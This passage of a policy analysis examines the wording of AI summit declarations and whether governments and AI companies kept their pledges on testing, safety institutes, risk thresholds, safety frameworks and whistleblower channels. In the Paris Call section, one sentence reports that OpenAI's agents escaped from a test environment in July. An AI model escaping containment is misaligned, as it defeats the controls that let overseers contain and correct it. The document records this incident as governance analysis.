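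Officials can also use a signature to argue for action at home. A civil servant who wants money for testing models can point to a text that the prime minister signed. Governments sometimes guard against this kind of use. Before the Paris summit, Italy voted with the other EU members to let the Commission endorse the declaration. It then entered a statement in the minutes reserving the right to decide later whether to join the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", because too few details were available. Nobody could have forced Italy to join, but its diplomats evidently thought that somebody might read the endorsement as a promise to take part.

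Declarations also sometimes lead to binding law. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without legal force, and in 1966 it adopted two treaties based on it. That 18-year gap suggests that an AI declaration may not lead to binding law soon. Legislators can copy a promise into law only if they can tell who is supposed to do what, and campaigners need to know the same before they accuse a government of breaking its word.

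### Four questions for each clause

A reader can go through a declaration clause by clause and ask:

1. Who must act?
2. How strong is the verb?
3. Is there a date?
4. Who checks?

"We" normally means the signatories, but drafters often write "companies" or "all relevant actors" instead, or don't name anyone. If a clause is about someone else, the signatory has expressed an opinion about what that party should do.

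Governments promise nothing when they "note", "recognise" or "acknowledge" something. "Take note of" is especially weak, and the UN General Assembly has decided that in its own resolutions the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. "Welcome", "commend" and "support" express approval, often of work already under way. "Encourage" and "call for" are requests. When governments "aim", "seek", "strive", "plan" or "intend" to do something, they describe their own future conduct without guaranteeing it. The strongest verbs in these texts are "resolve", "agree" and "commit". None of the seven texts uses "shall", the word treaty drafters use.

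A strong verb commits a signatory to little if the rest of the clause is vague. The governments in New Delhi "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", and it is hard to imagine how anyone could break that promise. Qualifiers also weaken commitments. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. One of these is in its most important sentence about frontier risks, where governments resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves open whether they will act at all.

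A date is useful if it sets a deadline for an action. The date of the next meeting doesn't count, although it may help outsiders know when to ask questions. A useful check needs someone other than the signatory, with access to the facts and freedom to publish them.

### The Call for Control, clause by clause

All three demands in the Call for Control are worded as things the signatories "call for". In the copy published by the President of the Republic of Finland, one demand is addressed to companies, another to governments and regional organisations, and the third to UN member states.

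The signatories want companies to "develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Because the sentence is about protocols that companies develop, "mandatory" most naturally means that a company should write a rule for itself and never release a model without following it, rather than that the law should require testing. No signatory promises to pass such a law, so a government could sign, leave its own law unchanged and still do everything it said it would.

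Evaluators should also have "sufficient access to assess risks". The leaders didn't specify who would decide whether access was sufficient, or what makes an evaluator "qualified". A company could give outside evaluators two days with a model and claim to have met the demand, even if the evaluators said they needed two months.

The eight EU members on the list already have binding rules on part of this. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Act predates the Call, so campaigners can't count it as a result.

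The signatories came closest to promising something themselves in their demands on governments and regional organisations, because they belong to that group. They want it to "further develop and coordinate common standards", to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and to ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Each item would need money or staff, but no signatory offered any. The words "further develop" also make the first item easy to satisfy, since most of these governments were already taking part in some discussion of standards.

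The third demand is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution". The 20 signatory states are all UN members, but the European Commission is not. A state could say it had explored the idea after raising it once in a debate. Nobody has yet defined the "capability thresholds" at which the institution would convene states, and there is no body that could verify anything.

The text contains no deadline, only a statement that industry, governments and society "must act now". It does not require signatories to report on what they have done. The shared reporting in the second demand covers accidents and attacks involving AI, not governments' progress. The leaders did write "We must address these risks and strengthen oversight", but that is too general to count as a commitment by any one of them.

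To answer all four questions, the leaders could have agreed to each present a bill on pre-release testing by the end of 2027 and publish a yearly report on its progress for an independent body to review. They made no such commitment, so a campaigner can't accuse a signatory of breaking the Call by failing to legislate. But if a signatory later opposed a testing law at home, the campaigner could ask why it expected companies to do voluntarily what it would not require of them.

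### The other six texts

The table below applies the same questions to the other declarations. The count includes each sentence in which signatories use "resolve", "commit", "agree", "will", "plan", "intend", "aim", "seek" or "strive", or a close variant, about their own future conduct. It excludes hopes, ambitions and anything they "look forward to". A few sentences are borderline, so another reader might reach a slightly different total.

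| Text | Sentences on signatories' own action | Strongest words on safety | Date for an action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 5 | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | None | Nobody |
| Seoul Declaration | 3, plus 3 in its annex | "strive to promote cooperation on safety research" | None | Nobody, though the annex mentions an intention to "report progress" |
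| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 16 | "plan to collaborate" on thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" | Nobody |
| Paris summit declaration, 2025 | 2 | "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | None | Nobody |
| New Delhi Declaration | 2 | None on safety; "will work to foster shared understanding" of AI | None | Nobody |
| Paris Call | 8 that cover governments, 3 for developers alone | "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" | None | National authorities and outside evaluators check developers; nobody checks governments |

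The Call for Control scores zero by this count, below the New Delhi Declaration, even though the Call's signatories said far more about danger. The count includes only what governments promised to do themselves. Clear warnings and demanding requests to others add nothing to the score, and a trivial promise counts as much as a serious one.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement has the highest total, but only four of the 16 sentences deal specifically with safety. Most of the others cover topics such as AI education and the use of AI in industry. In the Australian Government's copy, the ministers say they are "committed" four times: to an environment that supports innovation, making AI resources more available, AI education and advances in the technology. On safety they use "plan" and "aim", except in one sentence, where they "resolve" to work on future reports about risk.

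Their clause on thresholds for severe risk is the most specific. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This is the only clause in the six texts that sets a date for something the signatories would do. Even so, a ministry that joined the discussions and proposed nothing could say it had complied.

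Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024) as a commitment to develop shared thresholds, under a headline about governments setting "red lines". The British government's web page for the statement introduced it as an agreement on "concrete steps". Both descriptions overstate what the ministers signed. A campaigner who relies on either may therefore accuse a government of breaking a commitment that is not in the text.

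The Bletchley Declaration also gets credit for things that aren't in it. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government listed the scientific report under Bengio and the new AI Safety Institute as achievements alongside the declaration. Neither appears in the text. Its signatories resolved to "support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research", which could mean funding a laboratory or only sending someone to a conference.

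### Safety institutes in the Seoul texts

In paragraph 4 of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders wrote that they "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants "to create or expand" AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". Nobody promised in Seoul to set up an AI safety institute, though this is the sentence most easily mistaken for such a promise.

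A country with no institute and no plans for one could honestly sign that sentence, because it expresses support for what participants were already doing. The "and/or" means a research programme would also count. In the annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the same leaders praise work already in progress when they "commend the collective work to create or expand" public or government-backed institutions. They also express a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

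In their text the next day, the ministers affirmed the "unique role" of the institutes and planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", but they did not mention creating or expanding institutes. New Zealand, for example, signed only this second text, so it had not endorsed the words "create or expand". Anyone using Seoul to argue for a national institute needs to know which text their government signed. They can fairly argue that the government supported such institutes abroad and would be consistent if it set one up at home.

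### Paris and New Delhi

The 2025 Paris declaration is largely a record of the summit. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. In it, the governments report that they "have discussed" energy and that founding members "have launched" a platform for public interest AI. On safety, they promise to "keep addressing" risks to information and to "continue the work on AI transparency". A government that already did a little of either could comply without changing anything.

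Signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel, both of which they had already accepted in a UN agreement. They looked forward to several conferences at which they could "follow up on our commitments", but no one had the task of preparing a report for any of them.

In the New Delhi declaration, reprinted in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), governments use the phrase "take note of" six times, including for a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a playbook on training workers. The signatories did not commit to join, fund or follow any of them. A developing country that wants computing power or training can cite the declaration as evidence that others recognised the need, but not as a promise to provide either.

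### What the Paris Call adds

The signatories of the Paris Call made more detailed promises than the signatories of any earlier text in the series. They "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared repository that the public can use. According to the full text on Government.nl, the repository could include test results, risk assessments, benchmarking tools and methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If every laboratory reported results in the same way, outsiders could compare models and smaller countries could reuse tests they can't afford to develop.

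But it isn't clear whose evaluations these are, since "we" covers governments, companies and researchers. The signatories also didn't decide who would run the repository or what counts as "non-sensitive". A company could reasonably withhold instructions for making a weapon, but it could also withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. The signatories recognise that the international network of AI safety institutes can help to make results comparable, but they didn't assign it that task.

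The text's commitment to incident warnings is weaker in the detail than in the opening. Policy makers, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but they then only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious ones. These include "AI control incidents", which would presumably cover agents escaping from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, and early signs of serious harm. The text sets no deadline for companies to warn anyone. Signatories also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they can still decide against one.

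The whistleblower clause is the best one for campaigners. In it, policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The clause specifies who must act and uses a strong verb, "commit", and outsiders can find out whether a channel exists. It lacks only a deadline and someone to check compliance. A government would probably need legislation to protect employees from dismissal or lawsuits, so this clause is also the most likely to require a change in national law.

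It will still do little for many of the people who know most about frontier models, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and the US didn't sign. An engineer in San Francisco could use a reporting channel in Oslo, but Norwegian law would not stop an American employer from firing her. The developers only "recognize the importance" of reporting lines that protect their researchers.

On liability, governments "recognize the need to ensure that legal frameworks clarify responsibilities and accountability" for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they don't specify who should pay. A parliament could clarify the law by making developers pay for all the harm their models cause, or by capping what they owe. The clause mentions both the interests of victims and "legal certainty" for AI companies, so either side could cite it. ABC Color's account of the Élysée's communiqué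 described this recognition as a commitment to clarify responsibilities, much as the summaries of Seoul had done with thresholds.

The strongest-sounding promise, to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", applies only to standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so it requires nothing where no authority has done so. It is also unclear who would be at fault if a company ignored a standard, because companies and governments made the promise together.

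The developers' own promises are more specific. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise applies only to operations "within their control", and a company can't switch off copies of a model it has released for anyone to download. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that other people will remove the safeguards from such models. BetaKit pointed out that nobody yet knew how the commitments would be enforced.

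### Is vague wording a defect or a price?

Stanciuc, who reported CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks enforcement, also pointed out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, a developer can evaluate a model, find that it is dangerous, publish the result and release it anyway without clearly breaking its word. The main objection to vague wording is that nobody can show that a signatory has failed to keep its commitments.

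Diplomats have long used ambiguity deliberately. The article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* refers to a "calculated ambiguity" in the political agreements of the Second World War, including Yalta and Potsdam. The ambiguity made these agreements easier to reach, but people later drew conflicting conclusions about what the parties had intended.

The defence of looser wording is that fewer governments would sign a firmer text, which is why hosts who want consensus give way on disputed clauses. Oyarzábal warned the International Law Commission that its search for legal clarity might deprive states of a kind of instrument they increasingly need in a fast-moving and specialised world. He was worried about legal effects, but a similar argument applies to wording, since precise technical limits could be out of date within a year.

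The seven texts support this defence only in part. The New Delhi and 2025 Paris declarations have the most signatories and only two sentences each about what those signatories will do. But in Seoul, 27 states, including the US, accepted 16 such sentences, and only 20 states signed the Call for Control, which has none. The host, the subject and the politics of the moment also affect who signs, so a vaguer text won't necessarily bring in more governments.

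The argument that weak wording is needed to get governments to sign also explains weak verbs better than missing dates. The ministers in Seoul accepted a target date for proposals on severe risks because they only planned to collaborate and had an ambition to produce something. A government that won't "commit" to a result may still agree to a deadline for discussing it, or to a progress report at the next meeting. Outsiders would then know when to ask what the government has done, even though it isn't obliged to succeed.

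## Checking whether signatories have delivered

None of the seven declarations gives an outside body the job of checking on governments, so anyone who wants to know whether a signatory kept its word has to do the work themselves. It takes four steps:

1. List the actions the signatories promised, using the words of the text.
2. Decide what would count as done before looking at the evidence.
3. Look for evidence from someone other than the signatory.
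4. Ask whether the action would have happened without the declaration.

People who skip the list tend to start from the achievements that governments advertise. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) counts the British AI Safety Institute among the practical results of the Bletchley summit. It is fair to credit the summit with the institute, but Britain could set it up without any action from the other 27 states that signed the declaration.

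Deciding in advance what counts as keeping a commitment is difficult. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which deals with companies' promises, warns that grading a vague commitment directly will produce a result that is open to interpretation. It suggests turning each commitment into "controls", specific arrangements that a reviewer can look for. For example, governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers in the Paris Call. The controls for that promise might be a public address for reports, a named office that reads them, and a rule against firing people who use the channel.

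The last step, judging whether the declaration led the government to act, matters most to somebody deciding whether a signature is worth the effort. A government that had already budgeted for an institute when it signed has still delivered, but the declaration deserves little credit. Useful evidence includes the dates of budgets and earlier announcements, and what comparable countries did without signing.

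### The scientific report

According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the British government commissioned a scientific report from Bengio at Bletchley, every country present welcomed the idea, and a panel of their representatives was to advise him. A reasonable test is whether his team published it in time for governments to use at the next summits.

An interim version of the promised report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* said the final version was expected before the Paris summit, and Bengio's team published it in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report. A second full report followed in February 2026, shortly before leaders met in New Delhi. The work has continued even though the prime minister who commissioned it left office and the hosts of two summits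 had little interest in its subject.

This report would probably not have existed without Bletchley, because the UN had no comparable panel at the time and Britain needed something to show for its summit. But most of the credit goes to Britain, which commissioned the report and supplied the staff who ran it. The other governments only had to name an adviser. Campaigners can cite the report as proof that a summit can produce something lasting, but not as proof that signatories keep their promises.

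*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, takes its classification of AI risks from the 2025 edition of the report, which has become a reference for people who work on the subject. Governments had commissioned the report as a shared account of the dangers, but according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's article for RUSI, the organisers of the Paris summit sidelined both it and the companies' safety frameworks.

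### Safety institutes

In the Seoul Declaration, leaders only expressed support for AI safety institutes, so a signatory without one has not broken a commitment. It is still fair to ask how many of the 11 signatories have an institute and when the plans for each began.

| Signatory | Body | Announced or founded | Under way before Seoul? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute, at first the AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Yes |
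| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at first the AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Yes |
| EU | AI Office | January 2024 | Yes |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Yes |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, within an existing research centre | May 2024 | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Yes, in the budget of April 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Announced around the summit it co-hosted |
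| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI | January 2025 | Not publicly |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | No |
| Germany | No national institute by the end of 2025 | | |
| Italy | No national institute by the end of 2025 | | |

Nine of the 11 signatories have a body of some kind, but the last column shows that six had founded or funded theirs before they signed. The declaration could have made the difference only for the other three, and two of those were summit hosts, which have a reason to announce something whatever they have signed. South Korea announced its institute around its own summit, and France announced one ten days before the meeting in Paris. Australia acted 18 months after Seoul, by which time many other things could have prompted the decision.

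The Bletchley summit is another possible cause of these institutes. The UK government told Parliament that countries at that summit had committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop state-led testing and safety research. If that commitment led any of them to build an institute, Seoul deserves less of the credit. Countries outside the group of 11 have built institutes too. India, which signed only the ministers' text, announced one in January 2025. Norway signed neither Seoul text, yet by November 2026 its institute was working with the British one. Governments seem to copy the idea from each other, and signing a declaration is at most one of their reasons for building an institute.

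Counting institutes also hides how different they are. Britain's has more than 100 technical staff and a much larger budget than the American one, while Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own. Several others belong to larger organisations, so their budgets are hard to isolate. France's institute coordinates existing public bodies and is not a new legal entity. A count would also not show that the American institute's purpose changed in June 2025, when the Trump administration took "safety" out of its name and put more emphasis on standards and competitiveness.

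### The network and its joint tests

In Seoul, leaders had hoped for an international network. Its members first met six months later, in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya had signed only the ministers' text. Germany and Italy had signed the leaders' text but took part only through the EU.

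Meetings are weak evidence of delivery, because officials meet all the time. Joint tests are better evidence, because several governments have to commit staff and computing time to the same work. The network has run at least three rounds of them. For the San Francisco meeting, the British, American and Singaporean institutes jointly tested one of Meta's Llama models to see whether they would get the same results. In early 2025, members led by Japan and Singapore tested models in a range of languages. That summer, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

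In these exercises, the members mostly studied the tests themselves, much as laboratories calibrate their instruments. Institutes that run the same test on the same model can get different scores because of small differences in setup, and the members wanted to find out why. They did not decide whether a company could release a model, and no company had to wait for them.

Britain and the US would probably have joined the network even without the declaration, since they had signed an agreement on joint testing on 1 April 2024, seven weeks before Seoul. It is less likely that Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission would have joined them so soon without a text in which leaders had named the project. Of the commitments governments signed in Seoul, the network is the one most likely to be a result of the declaration.

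The network has also lasted, although its members renamed it in December 2025, a change that fitted the American government's dislike of the word "safety". ABC Color reported that the signatories of the Paris Call wanted to draw on the network's work when they build a common framework for evaluating models. A government that signs a text today can therefore use a body that an earlier text helped to create, an influence that a list of broken promises would not show.

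### Thresholds for severe risk

The ministers' plan to develop proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit is the easiest promise to check, because it had a deadline. To keep it, governments needed to produce or approve a document proposing levels of risk or capability at which somebody has to act.

No such document appeared, although the OECD held a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI in the summer and autumn of 2024, and companies wrote their own thresholds. A month before the Paris summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, still listed visible progress on the earlier safety commitments as one of three things the summit's success would depend on. Both the French draft and the declaration then left out thresholds.

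The Seoul thresholds still do not exist. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues recommended that governments agree on red lines in advance and keep them ready in draft treaties for use after a crisis, advice that would make little sense if the thresholds were already in place. The signatories of the Paris Call set no thresholds either.

The wording was loose enough that the ministers may not have broken their word. But because the promise had a date, critics could say in February 2025, without any argument over interpretation, that the proposals were due and had not appeared. No single government was clearly responsible, because twenty-seven states and the EU had made the promise together and nobody was assigned to write the first draft. Every ministry could therefore blame the others. France, as the next host, was the obvious one to blame, and its officials had already lost interest.

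### The companies' safety frameworks

The companies' promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks was much easier to check because it involved named companies, a document and a deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework would name the thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable", the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, and the company would publish the details before the summit in France.

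Four more companies later joined the original 16. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added their names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened and the frameworks fell due. By the opening day, ten of the 20 companies had published a framework and xAI had published a draft, so a little over half were on time if the draft counts.

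METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A later copy of the list adds Nvidia, bringing the total to 12. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung as having failed to deliver too, which makes eight of the 20 signatories. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, as well as companies from France, the US, South Korea and the Emirates.

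A published framework can still fall short of the promise. The Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, graded the original 16 signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) said that most had failed on at least one component. It named Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which hadn't. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the tracker, so a small campaign group supplied the figures for an official account. MLex reported that at the Paris summit, Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface complained about phrases like "we may decide" and wanted legislation.

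### What a closer reading of the frameworks found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

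No company scored as much as 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, the subject that the ministers had left unfinished. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Several judged their own risks against their competitors', which would let standards fall across the whole industry without any company exceeding its limits. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had weakened earlier promises without a clear explanation.

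At Seoul the companies promised to publish frameworks, not to match the nuclear industry, so these scores don't measure compliance. Cohere may have kept most of its promise with a document that scored 8 per cent. The scores are also based on what companies wrote, and what they do may be better or worse. The study comes from SaferAI, and one of its co-authors, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, later signed the Paris Call. That is no reason to dismiss the study, since anyone can check its quotations, but most of the people who monitor these promises also campaign about them.

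The same caution applies to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that only five companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This isn't a compliance study either, since the nine included DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Its most useful finding here is that five large American developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU, though the Future of Life Institute judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth".

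It is unclear whether Seoul caused companies to write their frameworks or they would have done so anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on them. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's to September 2023, eight months before the summit. Four months after Seoul, only four companies had a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI then all published theirs in the eight days ending on the deadline.

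Six companies finished the same kind of document in the same week, which they would not have done independently. No law yet required the document, and the only thing the companies had in common was the deadline they had agreed to in Seoul. This is the clearest case in the record of a voluntary text changing what signatories did, at least on paper.

Anything after that is harder to credit to Seoul. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have to give regulators a framework. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. The voluntary Seoul pledge may have made these laws easier to write, because legislators could refer to existing documents. Once the laws were in place, they gave companies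 a stronger reason to keep their frameworks up to date than the 2024 pledge did.

A company can also remove the most important commitment from its framework. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That pledge was very close to the promise signatories made in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. Anthropic still has a published framework, so a simple count of frameworks still includes it among the 12 companies that delivered.

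### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. A journalist noticed the omission before any campaign did. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), published on 9 April, reported that a Google spokesperson did not answer a question about whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Google published a short "model card" 22 days after the release, and a 17-page document with actual test results on 28 April. The longer document mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

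PauseAI campaigned to hold Google DeepMind to its commitments. On 30 June it protested outside the company's London office with the message "Stick to your commitments", according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*. The group wants to stop frontier development altogether, but here it deliberately asked only for what the company had already agreed to do. PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of parliament. On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from across the UK accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The letter now has 63 names, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

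They asked Google DeepMind to treat any model the public can use as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say for each release which governments and independent groups had tested the model and when.

A Google spokesperson denied the charge, telling TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the AI Security Institute. Google had argued in April that the release was "experimental" and that a full report would come with the finished product. But it had already made the model available to all its free users, so the parliamentarians had good reason to reject the "experimental" label.

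Who was right depends on the clause. The companies had promised to assess risks before deployment and to be open about the results, but the commitments don't say how soon after a release they must publish a report. So in its background paper for the letter, PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of the commitment on testing. PauseAI had a stronger case on outside testers. In Paragraph VIII, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and others are involved in assessing their models. A company can meet that commitment by saying that no outsiders are involved, but it is much harder to meet by not answering a reporter who asks.

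Before the letter came out, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute and with three private testers, which it named, and that the institute had received the model only after its release. Google provided this information, which paragraph VIII calls for, five months late and to a reporter who was about to publish the letter. The campaign very probably contributed to the disclosure.

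Google's later conduct is more ambiguous. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the AI Security Institute early access, and it named the same three testing firms. That comes close to one of the letter's demands. But by then Google had also agreed to follow the EU's code of practice, which has its own requirements on outside evaluation, so the parliamentarians can't claim sole credit for the change.

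Other companies had done worse. TIME reported that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI had declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Joseph Miller of PauseAI said the group chose Google DeepMind because it is based in London. This was sensible for a campaign that needed British politicians, and a company that cares about its reputation for safety is also more likely to reply. The drawback is that this approach directs the most criticism at the most responsive companies and leaves alone those that ignore their promises.

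No campaign has managed anything similar with a government. The parliamentarians could cite a numbered paragraph to challenge a named company over a particular product, but no minister who signed the Seoul Declaration has given anyone anything that specific to cite.

### Has anyone measured governments' compliance?

There appears to be no systematic study of whether governments have done what they promised in the summit declarations. In early 2026 Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, promised in *Building Momentum* to track the commitments made at all four summits since Bletchley and to report how far each had got. In July it announced new tools for measuring progress on responsible AI, and its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field had plenty of principles but lacked proof. Partnership on AI has yet to publish results for the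 declarations.

The closest thing to a method comes from the University of Toronto, where researchers have long graded the promises leaders make at G7 and G20 meetings. They choose some of a summit's commitments and score each government +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The G7 Research Group then converts the average to a percentage, so that 0 becomes 50 per cent. For 20 commitments from the G7's 2025 summit in Canada, the average by June 2026 was +0.61, or 80 per cent.

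The figure for AI is higher still. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) gives an average of 92 per cent since 2018 and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. The average can't support that conclusion because it covers only four of 127 commitments, a total that also includes promises on quantum technology. The researchers chose the four as priorities, not at random, and at the time had assessed none of the AI commitments from the 2024 and 2025 summits, where leaders made three-quarters of the total.

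Vague wording also inflates the scores. One of the four was a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", on which the G7 governments scored 100 per cent. When the G20 Research Group assessed a commitment from the G20's 2023 summit to promote cooperation and discussion on AI governance, all 20 members got full marks, and it would be hard to score lower on a commitment that loose. On this scale, a government that attended a few meetings about the Seoul thresholds would earn at least half marks, even though the promised result never came.

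A better study would use the Toronto scale but report the four steps separately, so that readers could see when a government had complied with a promise that was easy or that it had already kept before signing. It would also have to cover every promise in a text, because researchers who choose a few can easily pick those with evidence already available.

Signatories could do some of this checking themselves. Nearly 60 governments, companies and other organisations support the Hamburg Declaration, a separate text on AI and development. In 2026 they published a first stocktake, the "Implementation Snapshot", according to *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs*, an account from the German development ministry (BMZ). The supporters reported on their own work, so the stocktake is no substitute for an independent check. But it shows that a voluntary declaration can include reporting and still attract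 supporters. The hosts of the AI summits have never tried including it.

### The 2026 texts so far

The New Delhi declaration contains little that can be checked. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticised the lack of any mechanism to track the declaration's voluntary commitments.

The Call for Control and the Paris Call are too recent for silence to count as failure. Most of the visible activity by signatories of the Call for Control since September has been talk, such as Norway's consultation with experts and the agreements Norway and Canada made with Britain. The five signatories that also signed the Paris Call accepted duties in it that they had avoided in September.

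Only some of this passes the fourth step. Canada was renewing an existing arrangement and might well have done so anyway. The Norwegian consultation was explicitly about the Call for Control, so it wouldn't have happened without it, but a meeting with experts is a very small result. A harder test is whether any of the 20 states proposes a pre-release testing law that it wasn't already planning.

It would help to record what developers were already doing before the Paris Call now, while that is easy to establish. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, but OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing such reports for years before November 2026, so a new report from either would show that an existing practice continues. The shared public repository of test results would be new, as would results in a standard format that outsiders could compare.

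The promise on whistleblower channels should be checked the same way. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, a year before the Paris Call, so Finland, France and the Netherlands can claim to have already kept much of that promise when they signed. Bahrain, Canada and Norway can't rely on the EU channel in the same way. A new law or reporting office in one of those three countries would be much better evidence that signing had changed something.

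## Australia from the Seoul Declaration to a national regulator

Australia is the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had no public plan for an AI safety institute when it signed, never hosted a summit in the series, and still went on to build an institute. A year later, it announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. Local campaigners left a public record of what they asked for and when, which makes Australia a good case for studying whether a declaration affects what a government does.

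Australia was one of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but signing seems to have changed little. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the declaration complemented the government's existing work on responsible AI. In May 2024 Australia joined the leaders in Seoul who supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. At home, the industry minister, Ed Husic, was instead holding consultations on responsible AI, which led to a paper on mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk systems.

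### The open letter of March 2025

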